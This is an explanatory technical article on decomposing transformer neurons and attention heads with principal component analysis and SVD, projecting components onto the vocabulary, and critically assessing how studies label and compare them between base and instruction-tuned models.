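# Principal components of transformer neurons and attention heads, and the concept labels given to them

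## Neurons, attention heads and principal components

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them, but nothing in them is labelled with its function. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the weights perform, and its first step is to choose which parts of the model to study. Two obvious choices are the neuron and the attention head, but each tends to take part in many unrelated things, so a short description rarely fits.

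Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, offers another way to divide a network into parts. A researcher takes all the neurons of a layer together, rather than one at a time, and finds the directions along which they vary most. A closely related method does the same for the matrices inside an attention head. Each direction favours some words over others. If the favoured words have something in common, a person or a language model can name it, and that name is the component's concept label. PCA was used on neural networks before the transformer existed. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow how the internal states of a small network changed from word to word through a sentence.

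### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the vector with the output embedding of each token in its vocabulary, which is another stored vector. The higher the product, the more probable the token.

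Because everything in the stream is a sum, a researcher can lift out the contribution of a single neuron or head and look at it as a vector in its own right. The individual coordinates of the stream are another matter. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 517 to mean anything, and the natural thing to look for is a direction. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, sits between the stream and each layer. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights and ignore the rest, and most work on weights does the same.)

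### Feed-forward neurons

Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part is the simpler one, because it treats every position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, without constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the vector that comes in from the stream, and K and V are weight matrices with one row for each neuron. Row i of K is the vector kᵢ that neuron i reads (its input weights). Row i of V is the vector vᵢ that it writes (its output weights). The neuron takes the inner product of x and kᵢ and passes it through the function f, which in the simplest case replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, mᵢ. The neuron then adds mᵢvᵢ to the stream, and the output of the layer is the sum of these terms over all its neurons. Geva and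 colleagues compare this to a memory in which the key kᵢ settles when an entry applies and the value vᵢ settles what the entry contributes.

A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The model that Geva and colleagues studied is tiny by current standards. It has a stream of 1,024 dimensions and 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536.

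Only mᵢ depends on the text. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are fixed after training, so a weight decomposition, which analyzes these vectors, does not require running the model. An activation decomposition uses the values the model produces while processing text, and it can give different results for the same layer.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a variant called SwiGLU. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the same way. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, which give two readings. It applies a smooth non-linear function to one reading and multiplies the result by the other. It still has a single output vector. For these models, "the input weights of a neuron" is ambiguous unless one specifies which of the two input matrices is meant. The activation can also be clearly negative,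 in which case the neuron pushes the stream away from vᵢ.

### Attention heads

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A head uses one matrix to determine which positions it reads from and another to determine what it adds to the stream from them. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) writes the first of these, the query-key matrix, as W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. If the row vector xₜ is the stream at position t, the head computes the score xₜ W_QK xₛᵀ for every position s up to and including t. After some rescaling, a softmax turns the scores into weights Aₜₛ, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each position.

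The output-value matrix, W_OV = W_V W_O (Dar and colleagues write it VO), determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The head adds the sum over s of Aₜₛ xₛ W_OV to the stream at position t. So if the head puts all its attention weight on one earlier word, it multiplies the stream's vector at that word by W_OV and adds the result to the stream at the current word.

Both matrices have as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions, but their rank is at most the dimension of the head, often 64 or 128. With a stream of 1,024 dimensions and a head of 64, the OV matrix has about a million entries but a rank of at most 64. Dar and colleagues split it into 64 pairs, each made of a column of W_V and the matching row of W_O. Each pair resembles a neuron, with one vector for reading from the stream and one for writing to it. However, the split is not unique, because we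 can mix the columns of W_V with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in W_O, which changes the pairs but leaves the head's output exactly the same.

### Why single neurons are hard to name

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. No reasonable label covers all four. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic.

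Such neurons are common. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of their model and collected the 25 sentence openings in the training text that most activated each one. Graduate students in language processing then described any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In a larger study, researchers had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8 out of 1 (Feldhus and Kopf, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, 2025). In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026), Nordfors finds the same mixing in a current model, Qwen3.8-27B, where most neurons contribute to several topics, languages and abstract patterns at once. But Nordfors does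 not disclose the method behind the neuron maps, so they deserve less weight than the older results.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. For example, two neurons give two dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions but can fit three concepts at 120 degrees from one another. At least one of the neurons must then respond to all three concepts. This works tolerably well as long as the concepts seldom occur together, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

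Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must distinguish four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for the first situation only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

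Some evidence also suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than their reputation implies. Standard scores may overstate their polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied these scores to texts with ambiguous words and found that about 57% of the input pairs behind the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may simply be responding to the word "bank". Ye and colleagues compared plain neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. Neurons and features scored in a similar range on all eight metrics of a standard benchmark. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed only about 200 neurons to account almost fully for how Llama 3.1 8B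 matches verbs to their subjects.

That last result shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of them can be labelled with a concept. Still, it weakens the argument that neurons must be abandoned because nobody can interpret them. A better argument for principal components is that a few dozen might summarise what a layer's thousands of neurons write, since many of those neurons may write in similar directions.

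### Principal components and singular values

The output vectors of a layer's n neurons form the rows of a matrix W, which has d columns for the d dimensions of the stream. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the centred matrix W_c. For any direction p, a vector of length 1, each neuron's coordinate along p is the inner product of its centred row with p. The squares of these coordinates add up to pᵀ W_cᵀ W_c p. The first principal component is the direction that makes this sum as large as possible. Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

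The principal components are the eigenvectors of the scatter matrix, W_cᵀ W_c, so one eigendecomposition finds them all. Eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each direction's eigenvalue, the amount of stretching, equals the sum of squares along that direction. Dividing the eigenvalue by the total of all the eigenvalues gives the component's explained variance, the share of the neurons' spread that lies along it.

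Singular value decomposition (SVD) gets to the same place without forming the scatter matrix. It factors any matrix into three, here W_c = U S Pᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal and have length 1, as do the columns of P, and S is diagonal with the singular values in descending order. Multiply out and U cancels:

W_cᵀ W_c = P S Uᵀ U S Pᵀ = P S² Pᵀ

The columns of P, the right singular vectors, are therefore the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value. The columns of U show how strongly each neuron takes part in each component.

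In a small example, four neurons write into a two-dimensional stream with output vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The vectors average to zero, so they need no centering. Their scatter matrix has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10), and its eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The first component, (1, 1)/√2, therefore explains 18/20, or 90%, of the variance, and the second, (1, −1)/√2, explains the other 10%. The first column of U is (½, ½, −½, −½), so all four neurons contribute equally to the first component, two in each direction, although none of them writes exactly along it.

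Centring is easy to forget, and omitting it can greatly change the directions found. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of all four vectors doesn't change the PCA components, because centring subtracts the shift along with the average. But an SVD of the shifted, uncentred matrix gives a first direction of roughly (1, 0.02), which is close to the direction of the average neuron.

Two other properties of components matter for labeling them. The sign is arbitrary, since (−1, −1)/√2 explains exactly as much as (1, 1)/√2. Components with equal eigenvalues also have arbitrary directions within the space they span. If the neurons had written (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), every direction in the plane would explain 50%, and the software could return any perpendicular pair. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, small changes in the weights can rotate the components a lot.

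For an attention head, the SVD applies directly to the OV matrix, usually without centring, because the matrix is a map rather than a collection of neurons. Each singular value corresponds to a pair of directions. The head reads the component of its input along the first direction and writes it along the second, scaled by the singular value. This also removes the ambiguity in Dar and colleagues' pairs, since the SVD gives a unique split, up to sign, as long as no two singular values are equal.

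PCA is inherently limited here because it returns at most d directions, all at right angles to each other, while Barez and colleagues point out that the underlying features tend to correlate or overlap. In the example, (2, 1) might be the model's direction for bread and (1, 2) its direction for cheese. PCA would return the line between them instead of either direction, and a reader of the word list might call that line food.

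### From a direction to a word list

A direction in the stream is still only a list of numbers. Vocabulary projection turns it into words by treating it as if it were the model's final vector: take its inner product with the output embedding of every word and read off the highest scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the trick in 2020, under the name "logit lens", for reading the stream partway through the model. It works just as well, mechanically, on a principal component. Give the four-neuron example a vocabulary of four words:

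| Word | Output embedding | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Score on (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter | (3, 2) | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| flour | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Tuesday | (2, −2) | 0 | 2.83 |
| verdict | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The top two words for the first component are "butter" and "flour", and "baking ingredients" is a fair label. Reversing the sign gives a list that starts with "verdict" and "Tuesday". The top two for the second component are "Tuesday" and "butter", which have no obvious common theme. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of words, so a reader sees only the top ten or fifty, and a list that short can look more coherent than the direction it comes from.

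How informative these words are depends on the layer. Geva and colleagues projected each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 it climbed to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. They suggest that the lower layers may not use the same space as the output embeddings, in which case the words projected from those layers would be largely unrelated to what the neurons do.

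Dar and colleagues extended the projection from output vectors to every weight in the model, including the neurons' input vectors and the QK and OV matrices. Projecting these additional weights exactly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. They use its transpose instead, because the word lists from the standard inverse represented the vector poorly when only the top few words were kept. The method also assumes that the model scores words by a plain inner product at the end. This is true of the GPT models but not of BERT, which has an extra non-linear step there.

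### Base and tuned models

A base model has only had its first training on a large body of text, and further training turns it into a tuned model. The most common kind of further training is instruction tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model responds to queries with relevant, helpful answers (*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, 2024) instead of just continuing the text. The change can look shallow from the output alone. Lin and colleagues (2024), as reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), found that word probabilities shift mostly for stylistic words such as transitions, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

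In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied how tuning changes a model internally, partly by comparing labelled principal components of the feed-forward weights before and after tuning. In this kind of comparison, the researcher decomposes the same part of both models and lists, for each component, the words most strongly associated with it or the passages on which it is most active. A person or an annotator model (a language model used for labelling) labels each list, and the researcher counts the labels to see which have become more or less common in the tuned model.

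## Decomposing feed-forward neurons

Wu and colleagues wanted to see what instruction tuning changes, so they needed descriptions of each feed-forward layer that they could compare between a base model and its tuned version. They split each layer's output weights into principal components and described the first 300, because descriptions of thousands of polysemantic neurons would not have allowed this comparison. Their fullest results are for LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA made by other researchers. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each of the 32 feed-forward layers has 11,008 neurons. Both models use SwiGLU, but there is no need to choose between its input matrices, because the analysis uses only the output weights.

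### From a weight matrix to word lists

For a single layer, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take the output weight matrix W, with 11,008 rows (one output vector per neuron) and 4,096 columns.
2. Subtract from every column its own average, which gives the centred matrix W_c.
3. Form the scatter matrix, W_cᵀ W_c. Wu and colleagues call it the covariance matrix. It lacks the usual division by the number of neurons, but dividing would only rescale the eigenvalues.
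4. Find the eigenvectors of C, sort them by eigenvalue and keep the first 300.
5. Take the inner product of each of these components with the output embedding of every word in a vocabulary.
6. For each component, keep the 15 words that score highest.

This produces 9,600 word lists per model across 32 layers, without running any text through the model. ChatGPT then tries to name what the words in each list have in common.

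For step 5, Wu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's own vocabulary, which consists largely of word fragments, with one built from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. This makes the lists easier to read, but it also fills them with code and web addresses. A string such as "nltk.corpus.stopwords.words" is several tokens long, so it has no output embedding of its own, and one must be built from those tokens. Words that share a token will then tend to get similar scores. That may be why the eighth component of Vicuna's last layer lists "the", "theological", "theology", "theater" and "theorist", which ChatGPT labeled as words starting with "the".

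Ranking words by inner product also means that a word with a long embedding can score high on many directions, even perpendicular ones. Components 9 and 14 of Vicuna's last layer are perpendicular, yet they share a third of their words: reCAPTCHA, CAPTCHA, OWASP, ARISTOCRAT and sHSADLH. ChatGPT labeled one component "software development tools and concepts" and the other "acronyms and specific terms". Long embeddings are a likely cause of the overlap, though not the only possible one. Dividing each score by the length of the word's embedding would show how much of the overlap they explain.

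### Centring and the first component

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried a simpler version in 2022 on GPT-2, an older and smaller family of models from OpenAI. They took the SVD of both the input and output feed-forward weights, without centring them. One side of each matrix has the same dimension as the residual stream, so every singular value comes with a direction that they could project onto GPT-2's tokens. The top tokens describe what the layer adds to the stream in the case of the output weights, and what it responds to in the case of the input weights. Interpreting the input weights this way is easier to justify in GPT-2 than in LLaMA, because GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output tokens.

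Many of the resulting lists had a recognisable theme, such as politics or online business. As a control, Millidge and Black ran the same steps on matrices of random numbers and found no themes. In GPT-2 medium, few components after about the hundredth had a theme. That model's stream has 1,024 dimensions, so 100 components are about 10% of the total, whereas Wu and colleagues' 300 are about 7% of their total.

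What difference does centring make? If μ is the average output vector of the n neurons, the two scatter matrices are related by

WᵀW = W_cᵀ W_c + n μμᵀ

The uncentred matrix has one extra term, which stretches only along μ. When n|μ|² is much larger than the top eigenvalue of the centred matrix, the first uncentred direction is nearly the direction of the average neuron. In the four-neuron example with 10 added to every first coordinate, n|μ|² is 400 and the top centred eigenvalue is 18, so the first direction is close to that of the average neuron. This also affects the later directions, because they must all be at right angles to the first.

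Millidge and Black noticed that the first component of a feed-forward layer seldom had a theme. It mostly separated frequent words from rare ones, and sometimes picked up odd punctuation. The average neuron seems to account for this component only in part, if at all. Centring removes the average neuron, but when Wu and colleagues centred, the first component of Vicuna's first layer still began with "in", "I." and "and", and also had "for" and "to" among abbreviations like "U.S." and "Ph.D.". This is weak evidence because the models differ. Measuring the angle between μ and the first uncentred direction in the same layer would be a direct test and would take little computation.

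Neither choice is wrong. PCA describes how the neurons differ from one another, so it leaves out a direction that they all share. But the layer writes along that direction unless its activations sum to zero, so a full account of what the layer does should also examine μ separately.

### Which end of a component gets listed

Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the numerical routine may return either p or −p. Step 6 keeps the 15 highest scores, so it lists the words at one end of the component and omits those at the other.

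In the four-neuron example, if the routine returns (1, 1)/√2, the annotator sees "butter" and "flour" and answers "baking ingredients". If it returns (−1, −1)/√2, the annotator sees "verdict" and "Tuesday" and should find no common concept. The component counts as interpretable only in the first case, even though the layer is the same in both.

The neglected end of a component can also be meaningful. In the example, two neurons write toward the baking end and the other two write just as strongly toward the "verdict" end. In a SwiGLU model, a single neuron can write in either direction because its activation can be negative. Millidge and Black listed both ends of their components and found that the reverse end often had a theme of its own, for instance in layer 20 of GPT-2 medium.

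The obvious remedy is to list both ends, which would give 600 lists per layer instead of 300. This would matter most when comparing two models, where the same component could appear with its sign flipped and receive an unrelated label.

### How much the top 300 components cover

Wu and colleagues describe their components as "the major directions in which these patterns spread", where the patterns are the neurons' output vectors. "Major" seems too strong, since the top 300 components explain only 22.49% of the variance, averaged over Vicuna's 32 layers, and it takes almost half of all 4,096 components to explain about 80%. LLaMA's explained-variance curve is nearly identical.

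The 22.49% should be compared with the share of variance that the top 300 components would explain in a matrix with no structure. That share is higher than 300/4,096, or 7.3%, because even in a matrix of pure noise some directions have more variance than others by chance, and PCA ranks those first. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how unevenly the variance is spread in such a matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the law as a baseline for the weight matrices of several transformers, on the reasoning that a matrix starts out random and departures from the law show what training has done to it. Neither that paper nor Wu and colleagues' calculates how much variance the law predicts for the top 300 components of a matrix with the shape of Vicuna's, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

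Take a random matrix with n = 11,008 rows and d = 4,096 columns, with independent entries of equal variance, and let q = d/n = 0.372. Scale the eigenvalues of its scatter matrix so that they average 1. For large matrices, they fall between

a = (1 − √q)² = 0.152 and b = (1 + √q)² = 2.592

with density

ρ(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πqx)

The fraction of components with an eigenvalue above a cutoff t is the integral of ρ(x) from t to b. The share of variance they explain is the integral of xρ(x) over the same range. For the top 300 components, the fraction is 300/4,096 = 0.0732, and solving numerically gives t = 2.049.

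The second integral is easy to check by hand. Multiplying by x cancels the x in the denominator, and what remains is a half-ellipse centred at 1 + q = 1.372 with a half-width of 2√q = 1.220. Its total area is 1, and the part to the right of t is

(θ − sin θ cos θ)/π, where cos θ = (t − 1.372)/1.220

For t = 2.049, cos θ is 0.555, θ is 0.982 and sin θ is 0.832. The share is (0.982 − 0.462)/3.142 = 0.166. The same steps give the other entries in the random column:

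| | Vicuna | Random matrix of the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the top 300 | 22.5% | 16.6% |
| Variance explained by the top half | about 80% | 75.2% |
| Components needed to explain 80% | about half | 56% |

So noise alone would account for about three quarters of the 22.5%. The average component in Vicuna's top 300 explains about 3.1 times as much variance as the average component overall, compared with 2.3 times in the random matrix. Training has changed the spectrum, but only modestly. "The 300 longest directions" would be a more accurate description than "the major directions", since more than three quarters of the variance lies outside them.

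Even the modest excess could arise without any directions shared between neurons. The law assumes that every neuron's output vector has about the same length. If half the neurons instead had output vectors of zero and the rest had random directions, the formula would use 5,504 rows and give the top 300 components 21.3%, which is close to Vicuna's figure. This can't be exactly what happens in Vicuna, because the formula would also give the top half of the components 85%, which is too much. A better control would shuffle the entries within each row of the real matrix, which keeps the length of every neuron's vector but destroys any direction that the neurons have in common.

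Wu and colleagues interpret their figure differently, writing that the top 300 components are "expected to be interpretable since their accumulated explained variance is only 22.49%". The random matrix is a counterexample. Its top 300 components explain even less variance, so by this argument they should be even easier to interpret, yet Millidge and Black found only unrelated words in random matrices. Perhaps Wu and colleagues reason that if a few components explained nearly all the variance, each would have to cover many concepts, whereas a low share allows components to be narrower. That is reasonable, but a low share also allows them to be meaningless, so the case for interpretability has to come from the word lists.

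They also conclude from the smooth curve that the neurons do not concentrate on a few features. That seems right, but a random matrix also has a smooth curve, so the spectrum does not distinguish a diverse set of learned features from no learned features.

A flat spectrum also makes the individual components less reliable. In the random matrix, the top 300 eigenvalues lie between 2.05 and 2.59, so each differs from the next by less than 0.1% on average. Vicuna's eigenvalues are probably somewhat further apart, but unless the gaps are much larger, a small change in the weights can mix a component with its neighbours and produce a different word list. The space spanned by a block of neighbouring components is more stable than any single direction within it. The cutoff at 300 is also arbitrary, since component 301 explains almost as much variance as component 300.

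The same flatness makes centring more important than it looks. The largest eigenvalue of the random matrix accounts for only 2.592/4,096 of the variance, or 0.06%. If the average output vector is just 2.5% as long as a typical neuron's, n|μ|² already matches that, and in an uncentred SVD the direction of that average could be the first component.

### What the smaller components do

Explained variance measures how much the weights vary along a direction, which may not match how much the model's predictions depend on it. To test this, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each weight matrix by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. In Pythia, a family of open models made for research, deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, as expected. But for both the input and output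 feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

Staats and colleagues' other experiment, which bears more directly on tuned models, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They infer that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values.

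If that were true of instruction tuning, a comparison based on the top 300 components would miss much of what tuning does. It is too early to say so about Vicuna, because the BERT experiment deleted values from nearly all the weight matrices and so doesn't show the effect of the feed-forward output weights alone. And in Llama 3.1 8B, a later relative of the models that Wu and colleagues studied, the output weights had no unusually small singular values of the kind that mattered in Pythia. The singular vectors of those weights also barely lined up with the directions in which the neurons' activations vary on real text, so a prominent direction in the weights isn't necessarily one that the layer often uses. Staats and colleagues suspect that the SwiGLU design makes some of the output weights redundant.

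### Detector-effector units

To see when a component matters, write the layer's output in terms of the SVD. If the activations of all the neurons form the row vector m, and W has singular values sᵢ with neuron-side vectors uᵢ and stream-side vectors pᵢ, then

mW = Σ sᵢ (m · uᵢ) pᵢ

Each term has a detector, uᵢ, which measures how strongly a certain pattern of neurons is active, and an effector, pᵢ, the direction the term writes. Ignoring the final normalisation, the term directly adds sᵢ (m · uᵢ)(pᵢ · e) to the score of a word with output embedding e.

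In the original four-neuron example, s₁ is √18, or 4.24, and u₁ is (½, ½, −½, −½). If only the first neuron fires, with an activation of 1, then m · u₁ is ½ and the layer writes 2.12 along the first component. This adds 7.5 to the score of "butter". The second component adds 0.5, for a total of 8, which matches the result from the neuron's own output vector, (2, 1) · (3, 2) = 8. If the first and third neurons both fire with an activation of 1, however, m · u₁ is zero, so the first component contributes nothing on that text even though it explains 90% of the variance in the weights.

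Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, call these terms detector-effector units and use them to analyse the feed-forward layers of the GPT-2 family. They add Subspace Contribution Analysis, which ranks units by how much each contributes directly to the model's predictions, whereas PCA ranks them by the length of a direction in the weights. They report that, on GPT-2 models, the method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, had already argued for splitting attention heads and feed-forward layers into orthogonal singular directions instead of treating each head or layer as indivisible.

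The gain in speed is easy to believe, because an SVD involves no training. Xue and Andrzejak also claim that their units stay faithful to the original weights. The full set of terms does reproduce W exactly, but that doesn't make an individual unit meaningful, since any exact factoring of W does the same, including the trivial one into single neurons.

The word "detector" can also mislead. A detector from the output weights responds to a pattern of neurons, and one still has to find out what makes those neurons fire. A detector from the input weights does read from the residual stream, but its effector is a pattern of neurons before the non-linear function. A unit from one matrix therefore covers only half the path from the layer's input to its output, and the non-linear function prevents a simple pairing of the two halves.

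### Tiled SVD

A single SVD summarises thousands of neurons with one set of perpendicular directions. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, divide the neurons into groups first. They studied Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions and 9,216 feed-forward neurons per layer. By default, they split each layer's output weights into 18 tiles of 512 neurons, take the SVD of each tile without centring, and keep the top two directions. This gives 36 directions per layer, each with a trigger (the pattern of neurons that activates it) and a strength (its singular value).

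To score a direction, they ran the model on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed what share of the squared length of the layer's output lay along it, minus the share for a random direction. They call this the full-write energy lift. The averages for the feed-forward output weights, with whole-matrix SVD and the output vectors of high-norm neurons for comparison, were:

| Layer | Tiled SVD | Whole-matrix SVD | Single neurons |
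|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

Tiling scores about ten times better in every layer except the last, and Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises the weights poorly. But the measure all but guarantees this gap in scores. The directions from a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output add up to at most 1, and the average over 36 of them is at most 1/36, or 0.028. Directions from different tiles can overlap, so they have no such limit, and 36 copies of one good direction would score very well. The tiled average of 0.122 over 36 directions adds up to 4.4 times the entire output, which is possible only if many of the directions nearly coincide.

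On this reading, separate groups of neurons also seem to share a few strong output directions, as one would hope if principal components are to summarise a layer. The whole-matrix directions capture roughly 45% to 60% of the output (36 times 0.012 to 0.016) with under 2% of the available dimensions, so Gemma's feed-forward output on real text is concentrated in few directions. The output was not centred, so some of that concentration may come from a constant that the layer adds to every token.

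Duplicate directions do not raise the score on another of their measures. For each token, they picked the eight most active directions, combined them to fit the layer's output as closely as possible, and compared the fit with that from random directions. With one direction per tile, the advantage over random directions was 0.54 of the output in layer 6 and 0.29 in layer 25. Using 16 directions per tile changed each figure by less than 0.02. Manvi and Tajreen take this to mean that the extra directions are mostly redundant. They give no whole-matrix result on this measure, which would have been the fairer comparison.

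They report that all 182 weight matrices they examined passed their tests. Passing was easy because they tried several tile sizes for each matrix and kept the best one that passed, and the steering test required a correlation of only 0.05.

In their steering test, Manvi and Tajreen added each direction to the stream just after the layer's normalisation step, recorded how the scores of all tokens changed at the end of the model, and correlated the changes with the scores from vocabulary projection. The correlation was about 0.91 in the final layer, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and −0.03 to 0.07 in layers 0 to 5. In early layers, the words a direction projects to are almost unrelated to the words it makes more likely, because later layers transform the output of early ones. Geva and colleagues found much the same for single neurons. Vicuna's first layer yields some of the tidiest lists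 in Wu and colleagues' paper, including several made up largely of adverbs ending in "-ly". If Vicuna works like Gemma here, adding one of those components to the stream would not make adverbs noticeably more likely.

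## Decomposing attention heads

The output-value (OV) side of an attention head is linear, unlike a feed-forward layer, which has a non-linear function between what it reads and what it writes. Each component of the OV matrix therefore connects a direction in the residual stream at the attended word to one at the current word, so it has two word lists, one for what the head reads and one for what it writes. The query-key side, which determines which words the head attends to, is harder to decompose, and researchers have not agreed on a method.

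### Read-and-write pairs

The SVD writes the OV matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W_OV = W_V W_O = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is a direction the head reads, vᵢ is the direction it writes in response, and σᵢ is the singular value. Putting this into the formula for the head's output at position t gives

Σₛ Aₜₛ xₛ W_OV = Σᵢ σᵢ (Σₛ Aₜₛ xₛ · uᵢ) vᵢᵀ

The sum in brackets is a weighted average of how far the attended positions point along uᵢ. All the pairs share the same attention weights, so a head can copy several kinds of information at once but has to take them all from the same positions.

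In GPT-2 medium, W_V turns the stream vector into 64 numbers and W_O computes the head's output from only those numbers, so a head has at most 64 pairs. With 24 layers of 16 heads, the model has at most 24,576 pairs.

The smallest case is a head of dimension 1 in the two-dimensional stream of the earlier examples. Let W_V be the column (1, 1)ᵀ and W_O the row (1, −1). The only pair has u = (1, 1)/√2, v = (1, −1)/√2 and σ = 2. If the head attends to a position where the stream x is (1, 3), then x · u is 2.83 and the head writes 5.66v, or (4, −4). This adds 16 to the score of "Tuesday" and subtracts 8 from the score of "flour". If x is (−2, −1) instead, x · u is negative and the head writes (−3, 3), which subtracts 12 from the score of "Tuesday" and adds 6 to the score of "flour".

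So the head uses both ends of v, and a full description needs the words at both.

### Heads with a theme

Millidge and Black projected the write directions of GPT-2 medium's heads onto the vocabulary. Many heads in the late layers had one broad theme, with each component covering an aspect of it. Head 10 of layer 22 is about writing and media. Its second component covers writing, the third and fourth cover recordings, the fifth and sixth cover journals and newspapers, and the seventh covers social media. Head 5 of layer 19 is about law, with components for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage.

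Other heads have less consistent themes. The components of head 8 in layer 22 relate to countries and cities, except for one about computer operating systems. Head 3 of that layer has no overall theme, but several of its components have clear ones, including frost, rain, the undead and dogs. Millidge and Black also show a head in which some components group punctuation and others have no recognisable pattern. As in the feed-forward layers, the first component mostly separates frequent tokens from rare ones.

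The words at the two ends of a component usually relate to different aspects of the same topic, but sometimes they are opposites. In head 3 of layer 22, fire words are at one end and ice words at the other. This makes sense if texts seldom contain both, because pushing "ice" down when "fire" is pushed up then does little harm.

To test the labels, Millidge and Black removed single components by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the matrix. On a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire", removing head 3's fire component lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing its other components did. Removing the component they call "ice" raised it. These results are good evidence that the labels describe what the components do in this head. They also suggest that the contrast between fire and ice is spread over more than one component, since removing two different components had opposite effects.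 Removing a component from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attribute to many heads and layers doing similar work.

Millidge and Black don't count how many heads are like these, and their claims about heads come from browsing. They estimated that labelling 50 components in every head of GPT-2 medium by hand would involve 19,200 word lists and take about 100 hours, and they spent their labelling time on the feed-forward layers instead.

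The division of a theme into aspects also deserves some caution. In the head whose singular values they plotted, the values decline slowly after the first few, so a small change in the weights could mix neighbouring components and divide "writing and media" along different lines. The theme of the whole head is safer. (Then again, a random rotation would tend to blend newspapers with Twitter, so tidy aspects are some evidence that the components are not badly mixed.)

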